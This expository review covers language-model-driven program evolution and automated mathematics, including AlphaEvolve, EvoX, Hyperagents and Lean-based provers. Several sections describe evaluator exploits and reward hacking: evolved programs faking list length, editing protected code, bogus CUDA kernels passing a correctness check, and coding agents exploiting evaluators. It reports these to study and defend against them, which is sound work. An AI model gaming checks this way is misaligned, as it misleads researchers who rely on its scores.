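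Georgiev and colleagues used a similar penalty in a problem about sets of whole numbers between 1 and N. For every a and b in the set, ab + 1 has to be divisible by a square larger than 1. The score was the size of the set divided by N, minus the number of pairs that break the rule. The size divided by N can't exceed 1 and each bad pair subtracts 1, so only a valid set can have a positive score.

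### Eleven mathematicians and 2,300 experiments

The hyperplane conversation comes from a three-month study at Google DeepMind in which 11 mathematicians used AlphaEvolve for their own research. All were faculty members or senior researchers at universities in the United States and Europe, and some rarely wrote code. They created more than 2,300 experiments in combinatorics, geometry and probability, about 200 each, and published several papers on the results.

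The mathematicians used an interface that the team had developed over nine months with experts inside the company. The user describes a problem in ordinary language, and an assistant based on a language model drafts the problem statement, the seed program, the evaluation function and code that draws each solution. The assistant's prompt includes advice from experienced users, such as to ask for a program that searches for a solution rather than for the solution itself.

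The user can then test the draft before starting a full run. A critique agent, whose prompt lists common evaluator exploits, checks the setup for the same weaknesses. In internal tests, neither the users' descriptions nor the assistant's drafts were always right the first time. Participants expected this, and one found it easier "to see what it guessed and then try and correct it". They also restarted often. One representative participant ran a series of short experiments on a problem, adjusting the setup each time, before starting runs that lasted several days.

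Exploits still appeared regularly during the runs. In one case, a program created a new type of list with its own definition of length, which could give a false result to any evaluator that measured the list. The evaluation function was already outside the code that AlphaEvolve could change, so protecting that file was not enough. Another participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The assistant also sometimes damaged the rest of the evaluation code when asked to update one function.

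The study is good evidence that mathematicians with little programming experience can get publishable results from drafted setups, at least with expert support. It is much weaker evidence of how well the tools work. AlphaEvolve's developers ran the study, and the evidence consists mainly of interviews, messages and usage logs. No control group wrote its own setups or worked without the critique agent. Participants could also ask the developers for help and had no strict limits on computing. Bäuerle and colleagues describe the critique prompt as effective against common exploits, but acknowledge having limited empirical evidence for their tools.

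### High scores for the wrong reason

Evaluator exploits can be unintentional. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes one that looks like an ordinary programming slip. A language model's KV cache stores data about the text the model has already processed, and the search was for a rule that picks which entries to keep when memory is limited. One evolved program used a standard function that reorders all the entries and puts the k best at the end. The program lacked the next step, dropping the others, so it returned every entry. The evaluator didn't compare the number of entries returned with the memory budget, so it accepted a rule that discarded nothing.

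A later program in the same project changed code that should have stayed fixed. OpenEvolve's standard prompt did not mention the markers around the editable code, and OpenEvolve did not enforce them when it applied the model's edits. The researchers discarded this program and reported one from 191 iterations earlier.

Long searches make such accidents likely. If one candidate in 1,000 exploits a flaw, a run of 200 has an 18% chance of including at least one, and a run of 8,000 is almost certain to. An evolutionary search then generates more candidates from the high-scoring program.

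Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured how much this can distort a comparison. They ran three evolutionary systems on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 iterations for each combination, and compared them with independent sampling. One task was to schedule 300 transactions. AdaEvolve's best score was 5.06 times that of independent sampling, but the winning program had scheduled only three transactions. In the worst run, the 69 highest-ranked programs all used the same exploit. Oved and colleagues ran the leading programs again and counted only those that scheduled every transaction:

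| System | Best score relative to independent sampling | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 5.06 | 1.02 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| EvoX | 1.04 | 1.04 |

The correction to AdaEvolve's score was much larger than any real advantage evolution had in the experiment. Each method got the same number of tokens, so independent sampling, which uses shorter prompts, made about six times as many attempts as evolution. After the checks, evolution led by no more than 5% in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and system. The other three were all on the Heilbronn problem, where it led by 23% to 28%. The comparison probably understates evolution's advantage somewhat, because its scores were still rising at the end while independent sampling's had largely levelled off.

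Rerunning a program doesn't reveal every exploit. In a task about sending data cheaply between clouds, the evaluator calculated the cost from network data that the program submitted, so a program that submitted the wrong data would get the same low cost every time. To catch this, Oved and colleagues had to compare the submitted network with the real one.

Mathematical problems have similar weaknesses. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 23 of Georgiev and colleagues' 67 problems and matched it for 36. Each result is only as reliable as the check behind it. Georgiev and colleagues warn in particular about evaluators that test only selected points when a condition must hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative.

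Suppose an evaluator checks that a function is never negative by testing it at 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on. The function −sin²(1000πx) passes because it is zero at all of these points, even though it is negative everywhere between them. A safer check uses a limit L on how steeply the function can rise or fall. Every x is within 0.0005 of a tested point, so if the function is at least 0.0005 × L at each tested point, it can't be negative anywhere. Here L is 1000π, so the tested values would have to be at least 1.57. They are all zero, so the function fails.

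Using a language model inside the evaluator creates other loopholes. In a guessing game that Georgiev and colleagues set up, evolved programs had to identify a hidden function, partly by questioning a cheap language model that knew the answer. The model had instructions never to reveal the function completely, but some questions led it to include the formula in its reply. The best programs then got faster at obtaining such replies. Georgiev and colleagues fixed this by limiting the model's replies to "yes" or "no", though it still often gave the wrong answer.

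Exploits of the evaluator also occur outside evolutionary search. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for such exploits, reports explicit cases in two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known public case involves Sakana AI, a Japanese company that used language models and evolutionary search to write faster CUDA kernels. These are low-level programs that run operations on Nvidia's graphics processors. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported speedups of up to 381 times for one operation and 147 times for another. They also released a dataset of about 30,000 kernels, which they described as verified.

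The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user then examined some of the kernels, and several turned out to be bogus. In a later statement, quoted in the Hackster article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), Sakana admitted that some kernels had bypassed the correctness check through a memory flaw in the evaluator.

Later that year, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, examined the benchmark as well. On 200 tasks from KernelBench, the standard benchmark for such kernels, their new system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times. When they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49 times. Some kernels had passed KernelBench's check with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

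A few results like these can dominate an average. Among 200 tasks, one fake 120x speedup adds about 0.6 to the mean, so three would raise it from 1.49 to more than 3.13. A median is much less sensitive to extreme values, and the median speedup in the original announcement was only 1.34 across all 250 tasks.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, noted problems with about 40 of KernelBench's tasks. In some tasks, the correct outputs are very small numbers. If they are all below 0.00001 and the evaluator allows errors of that size, a kernel can pass by returning zeros. KernelBench also tested each kernel on only one input configuration, so a kernel could pass even if it failed on every other configuration.

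### Making exploits harder

Lange and colleagues responded with a stricter benchmark that tests kernels on varied inputs and starting states and measures running time in several ways. The largest speedup they report on it for single operations is about 2.5 times. Hidden tests, which the search never uses, provide further protection, as they did for ALE-Bench programs. Retesting the winners helps correct for lucky scores, as it did for agent scaffolds.

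Mathematical objects can often be checked exactly. In a problem about how often n points can lie on m lines, Georgiev and colleagues allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts, which a computer can check without rounding. This made the evaluator safer but also made the search space smaller, because some valid arrangements don't fit these restrictions.

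AlphaEvolve was also applied to a three-dimensional version of the moving-sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that can get around the corners of a corridor. Its best shape had an estimated volume of 1.84, but a rigorous check of the whole path guaranteed only 1.81. Both figures are higher than the estimate of 1.77 for the best earlier candidate. Engineering also uses strict checks. When AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, the change had to pass robust verification, according to Google DeepMind (2025). Proof checkers apply strict checks to mathematical arguments. But even an exact check covers only the conditions someone wrote down. The Olympiad evaluator could count tiles perfectly and still reward programs that worked only for perfect squares.

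Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* divides evaluation into three stages. The first immediately gives a huge penalty to any program that does not compile or has security problems. The second runs the program and tests whether it is correct, and the third measures its performance. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit for correctness, so that a program that passes four of five tests scores 0.8. This helps the search, but if partly correct programs can also earn credit for speed, the penalty for failing a test must be larger than any fake gain. Otherwise, a kernel that loses 20 points for failing a test and gains 120 for a fake speedup would beat a correct one that gains 2. The guide suggests penalties of 10,000 or 100,000 to prevent exploits.

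Language models can inspect candidates as well. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a second agent reads each program that passes the evaluation. If it flags an exploit, the search can't use that program to produce others. Lange and colleagues used models to look for three types of error in kernels. On balanced sets of 30 kernels, where guessing would be right half the time, the models were right 73% to 82% of the time. That accuracy is useful for choosing which kernels to test on hardware, because the hardware test can still catch a faulty one, but it would be weak protection on its own. If an inspector misses one exploit in five, independently each time, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 89%.

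People can spot results that make no sense. The mathematicians in Bäuerle and colleagues' study rarely assessed the programs, which could exceed 1,000 lines, and relied more on scores and pictures of the results. Careful checking can be limited to the most promising candidates. Oved and colleagues reran a program only if it would beat the best valid one so far, which meant rerunning about six programs per run instead of 200. Publishing the candidates also helps. An outsider could find Sakana's bogus kernels because the company had released them.

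### Has the human contribution moved to the evaluator?

AlphaEvolve users specify less about what a program may contain than the designers of DARTS did, but they have to do more work on the score. Cheng and colleagues see a similar change in research on computer systems. They divide a typical project into five stages, and code evolution automates two of them, designing solutions and testing them. In their survey of more than 30 researchers, those two stages took about 40% of the time. Researchers still have to formulate the problem, build the evaluation framework and write the paper. Even if the automated stages took no time, a project would take 60% as long as before, so researchers could complete at most 1.67 times as many.

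These figures describe effort, not its effect on the result. Someone may spend weeks on a simulator that hardly changes the result, while a simple count of scheduled transactions removed a fivefold lead. The evaluator's effect is also hard to separate from that of the search space. For example, partial credit doesn't change which sets of hyperplanes cut every edge, but like a well-designed space, it affects which sets a search is likely to find.

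To find out whether the search space or the evaluator matters more, researchers would need an experiment that varies both. They could keep the model, search strategy and budget fixed, and let the model change either one function or the whole file. They could run each version once with a pass-or-fail score and once with partial credit, then judge all the winning programs with an exact test that none of the searches had used. The experiment would have to cover many problems, because partial credit probably matters most where complete solutions are rare. Oved and colleagues' correction shows that a flawed evaluator can matter more than the choice of search method, but they did not vary the search space.

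Measuring where people's effort goes would be easier. Google DeepMind logged the seed programs and evaluation functions of all 2,300 experiments in the mathematicians' study. Counting how often each changed between restarts would show how much of the revision went into the evaluator.

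## Can language models write the formulation and the evaluator themselves?

A mathematician still corrects the assistant that drafts AlphaEvolve setups, but several newer systems leave less for people to do. Some let a model rewrite the search procedure, others need only a formal statement of a theorem, and a few start with a research question whose answers no program can score.

### A search that rewrites its own strategy

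In *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), people specify the problem and its evaluator, and a language model rewrites the search strategy. The strategy determines which earlier program to change, which others to show the model for inspiration, and whether to ask for a small refinement, a redesign or a change of any kind.

A run starts with a strategy that picks programs at random and uses it for a window of W attempts, a tenth of the budget. If s₀ and s₁ are the best scores before and after the window, the strategy gets a score of its own:

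J = (s₁ − s₀) · log(1 + s₀) / √W

The logarithm gives more weight to improvements on an already good result, so a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 counts 1.45 times as much as one from 0.5 to 0.6. When the gain in a window falls below a threshold, GPT-5 writes a new strategy, using the earlier strategies, their values of J and a summary of the programs found so far. The search then continues with the same programs.

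People wrote the formula for J and chose the window, the threshold and the three types of change. They also supplied the task's evaluator, and J depends entirely on it. If a program exploits a flaw in the evaluator, the strategy that led to that program also gets a high J.

In one task, programs had to filter noise out of a changing signal. The evaluator combined four measures: closeness to the signal, smoothness, delay and false changes of trend. Picking programs at random raised the score from 0.499 to 0.530, where it stalled. EvoX first refined only the best program, which didn't help. It then paired programs with different strengths, such as a smooth but slow filter and a faster one, which raised the score by 0.119, the largest single gain. Later it asked for redesigns and then for fine adjustments, and the final score was 34% higher than with random picks. The pairing worked because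 people had built an evaluator with four separate measures.

Liu, Agarwal and colleagues compared EvoX with OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve on 14 mathematical and systems tasks, using two models and three runs each. In their tables, EvoX had the best average or tied for it in 23 of the 28 combinations of task and model. On the Heilbronn problem, they also started EvoX from each of four fixed strategies, and it got a better result every time than that strategy did alone. This second comparison is a more direct test of rewriting the strategy, but it covers only one problem, and evolution had its largest lead over independent sampling on that same problem in Oved and colleagues' tests.

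### Agents that edit their own improver

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let a system change more of itself. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the job, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including its own code. The first meta agent is told only to modify any part of the codebase. The system archives every working version and tends to create new ones from those that score well and have few offspring. It builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a coding agent that edited itself but relied on a hand-written procedure to decide what to improve.

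One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper. Another was to write reward functions, which score a simulated four-legged robot's movements while it learns. The table gives median scores on held-out tests over five runs of 100 iterations:

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hyperagents without the archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
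| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| DGM that people customised for each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The starting score of zero exaggerates the progress on paper review, because the initial agent failed only by answering in the wrong format. Hyperagents did significantly better than the versions without an archive or with a fixed meta agent, but not significantly better than the customised DGM. Letting the system edit its own improver therefore seems to have replaced the customising that people would otherwise do for each task, but without clearly improving on it.

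In the robot task, the agents wrote their own evaluators, in the form of reward functions. They practised by writing rewards for walking forward, then had to write one that would raise the robot's body as high as possible. Training on their rewards led to slightly better results than training on the height measure (0.372 against 0.348). Their rewards nearly always made the robot jump, while those from the customised DGM often left it standing tall. So a score written by a model can guide a search better than the target people care about. But people defined that target, as well as the measure of walking used to judge the agents during practice.

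Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the meta agents had become better at making improvements in general. They gave the meta agents a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad problems, with experts' grades as the standard. Each meta agent had 50 iterations to produce a better grader and could not change itself. The original meta agent's median result was 0.0. Meta agents from the earlier runs reached 0.620, even when they started from the original task agent. These meta agents had added tools such as a record of past scores and a memory of what had worked.

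This head start shrank in longer runs. After 200 iterations in which the meta agents could keep changing, those from earlier runs reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610. The difference was not significant.

People still fixed the evaluator, the task data, the underlying language model, the number of iterations and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues say this was for safety, to make runs comparable and to prevent evaluator exploits. They also report early attempts to let the system edit the rule for choosing parents, but not the evaluator.

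### One proof checker for every theorem

In mathematics, a general proof checker can replace the separate evaluator that each AlphaEvolve problem needs. Lean is a programming language for definitions, theorems and proofs, and its compiler checks every step of a proof. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a system built around Lean. The user supplies a Lean file that states the theorem and has "sorry" where the proof should be. As in AlphaEvolve, markers show which parts the model may change. Another program checks that the model has not altered the theorem or added an axiom to help prove it.

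A collection of open problems from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* shows how much work language models can save by writing the formulation and the evaluator. Each problem has its own verifier, and the main cost is paying mathematicians to formulate the problems and build the verifiers. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), a solution that passes the verifier still enters the headline count only after a mathematician confirms it.

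Tsoukalas and colleagues ran their most elaborate agent on 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators, which others had already written in Lean. It solved nine, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars each, not counting the 344 failures. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

Lean only checks whether a proof is complete, so it cannot score partial progress. To guide the search, a cheaper language model ranked unfinished proofs by how clear, plausible and original they were. The system turned these rankings into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A proof rated 400 points above another should rank above it ten times out of 11.

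The model-written ratings had flaws. Many of the highest-rated unfinished proofs moved the whole difficulty into one unproved step that restated the theorem in slightly different words. Telling the model not to do this didn't stop it. Others relied on "established results" that didn't exist. Much like evaluator exploits, these proofs scored well without solving the problem, but Lean would never have accepted them as complete. A model can therefore safely assign partial credit when the final decision depends on an exact check, although an inaccurate rating still wastes computation.

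### Who writes the theorem?

Lean can confirm that a proof matches its statement, but not that the statement expresses what the mathematician meant. The Lean versions of two of the Erdős problems used the ordinary density of a set of whole numbers, which is the limit, as N grows, of the share of numbers up to N that belong to the set. The agent's proofs exposed this as a mistake. Experts changed one statement to use lower density and the other to use upper density, and the agent solved both corrected problems.

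In another case, the agent solved a question from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. The question was about real-valued functions, but Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The agent could not immediately settle the intended version. A numerical search suggested a counterexample, people wrote the claim in Lean, and the agent proved it.

For the OEIS conjectures, a language model also wrote the formal statements. Gemini translated all 492 into Lean, and the agent first had to prove that each formal definition gave the right first few terms. This check catches many errors but not all, because different sequences can start with the same terms. For example, the powers of two and the maximum number of regions into which chords joining n points divide a circle both begin 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, but their next terms are 32 and 31 respectively. People therefore reviewed the proved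 statements by hand, and the 44 successes are those they judged to be correctly formalised and previously unproven.

This is the clearest case here of a model writing many formulations, although the conjectures already existed in words. People could also leave part of a statement for the agent to fill in. In a problem about an optimisation algorithm, Tsoukalas and colleagues let the agent choose the step-size schedule while it looked for a proof, and it found a schedule with a better guarantee than the known one.

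A model can also write a formal proof from a finished paper. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalised all seven target theorems from two papers on Erdős problems, in about 27,000 lines of Lean. But the system received the theorem statements in a separate file, so it did not have to decide what the papers had proved.

### A simple loop against an evolutionary agent

Tsoukalas and colleagues then tested how much of the elaborate agent was necessary by comparing it with a basic one. The elaborate agent uses AlphaEvolve's approach, though it is not AlphaEvolve itself. Ten copies of its prover share a population of unfinished proofs and their ratings, and it can also call AlphaProof, a specialised theorem prover from Google DeepMind. The basic agent only edits the proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again, leaving notes for the next round.

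The basic agent solved all nine Erdős problems, given 100 independent attempts at each. The elaborate agent cost between a fifth and a half as much as the basic agent on two of the six problems in the main comparison, and about twice as much on the other four. On the two problems where it was cheaper, it also beat the basic agent with AlphaProof added, so sharing and rating proofs probably helped there.

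The comparison favours the elaborate agent because it covers only problems that this agent had already solved. It would miss any others among the 353 that the basic agent could solve. The choice of language model mattered more than the choice of agent design. Versions of the basic agent with smaller models solved none of the nine problems, and AlphaProof alone also solved none. Tsoukalas and colleagues write that simple loops had looked weak when they planned the project and that better models have since changed this.

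The checker can also become the bottleneck. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reports tests of another system, h1, on the same six problems. All of h1's attempts at problem 125, one of the two problems on which the elaborate agent had a clear lead, ran into Lean timeouts.

### 68 open problems and 722 manuscripts

General agents now attempt such problems without any skeleton for the task. *OEIS Open* (2026) uses a deliberately simple agent with a command line, a text editor and a tool that shows the remaining time and money. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom give every model the same 68 open Erdős problems and a budget of $300 for each.

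People mainly contributed by choosing the problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked the 68 from 652 unsolved ones. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) quotes him as saying that a human solution to any of them would have to be "worthy of a paper in a high-level journal". Fifty already had Lean statements, and AI wrote the other 18. According to Epoch AI, these have passed an initial review, but the team was still looking for more expert reviewers.

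GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The rate of 3% is close to the 2.5% of Tsoukalas and colleagues, but Bloom's problems are much harder on average. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and varied setups, which brought its total to five:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
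|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed. All attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved, although no successful attempt cost more than $1,384. Because the model has to write its proofs in Lean, the score may also understate what it can work out. An OpenAI model's disproof of an Erdős conjecture about unit distances took 18 pages, and a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

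Laboratories rarely include failures when they announce their results. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results from an internal version of Astra. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company as saying that finding the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 in total, and that people then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI did not report how many other problems it had tried without success.

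A formal proof also does not show whether a result is original. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting of the ten results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a much larger collection, 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The repository also contains Lean formalisations, and *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) already cites it. According to The Next Web, OpenAI says that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. The only check on those results is expert reading. OpenAI had written in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review. Experts have had little time to examine the new collection.

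### Research without an automatic score

Most research questions have no equivalent of Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave similar results.

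These are only two cases, and the judges may have been demanding because they had already answered the questions in their own way. Still, the agents had a formulated question and could write and run the code. They had to decide for themselves what would count as a convincing answer, and their decisions did not satisfy the experts.

In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues described Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, which are agents that do AI safety research. People chose which failures the agents worked on.

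The laboratories' own figures suggest that models do a large and growing share of the work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reports that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reports that more than half of the system's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention.

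These figures measure different things, and all come from the companies themselves. Anthropic also used its own models to rate who led the work. A high share of model-written code is weak evidence of who chose the question or decided what would count as success. OpenAI defines the intern as working under human direction and says that "people still set our research priorities".

### The regress argument

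If a model writes the evaluator, someone still has to decide whether it rewards the right thing. A second model could decide, but its judgement would need checking too. However many models are added, the checking ends at a standard set by people. On this argument, models can write any particular evaluator but can't take over all of the specification.

Zhang and colleagues describe a similar "infinite regress of meta-levels" among systems that improve other systems. Hyperagents avoid this regress for the improver, because the improver can edit itself, but not for the goal. Zhang and colleagues accept that every real system has "some fixed boundary", such as its hardware or its objective.

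The systems described so far all fit the argument. EvoX depends on a task score, the robot rewards on a measure of height, the Olympiad grader on experts' grades, and the provers on a theorem someone wanted to prove. But this is weak evidence that models could not set such standards, because Hyperagents deliberately kept the evaluator out of the system's reach.

The argument also leaves open how much the outer standard determines. An evaluator for circle packing is useful for one problem, whereas Lean's rules are the same for every theorem and don't specify how to prove any of them. Systems that are judged by a human standard can therefore need very different amounts of human work.

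One reply is that human researchers face the same regress. A mathematician doesn't invent the rules of proof, and a scientist's work has to satisfy referees whose standards came from others. People also write poor specifications. The original wording of the density problems was ambiguous, and conference reviewers often disagree. If having to meet standards set by others ruled out independent research, no human research would be independent either.

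This reply is right about standards in general, but in these examples the agents' proofs exposed problems with the standards, and people then changed them. When a proof showed that a density problem had the wrong definition, experts worked out what the question should have been. Green did the same for his functions. Kirgis and colleagues' experiment points the same way, since the agents had to judge their own answers without a written score and judged them differently from the experts. None of this shows that models can't learn to revise a standard, and most of these systems gave them no opportunity to do so.

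Another reply accepts that people set the final standard and asks how much they have to specify for each result. Suppose it takes a person h hours to prepare a problem, a share p of the problems leads to a success, and checking each success takes r hours. The human time per result is then

h/p + r

About one in 39 of the 353 Erdős problems was solved, so spending an hour preparing each problem would add about 39 hours of work per result. About one in 11 of the OEIS conjectures was solved, but Gemini wrote the statements, so people spent almost no time on preparation and mainly had to review the successes. People spent up to a few hours preparing each of Georgiev and colleagues' AlphaEvolve problems. The proof systems are therefore good evidence that language models can write the formulations, at least where someone has already stated the conjectures in words.

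As h falls, r matters more. If an expert needed ten hours to check each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, checking them all would take 7,220 hours, or more than three and a half years of full-time work. With a Lean proof, the expert only has to check the statement, the originality and the importance of the result. Where no formal check exists, as in the research that Kirgis and colleagues studied, an expert has to judge the whole result.

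Hours are an incomplete measure because a quick decision can matter a great deal. Choosing 68 problems from a list of 652 takes far less time than solving one, but it largely determines whether the solutions will interest anyone. Programs have long been able to propose questions. In 1996, a program called Graffiti conjectured a limit on how many end points a tree connecting all the points of a graph can have, and Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent has now proved it. Programs produced both the conjecture and the proof, but members of the team chose which problems the agent should try.
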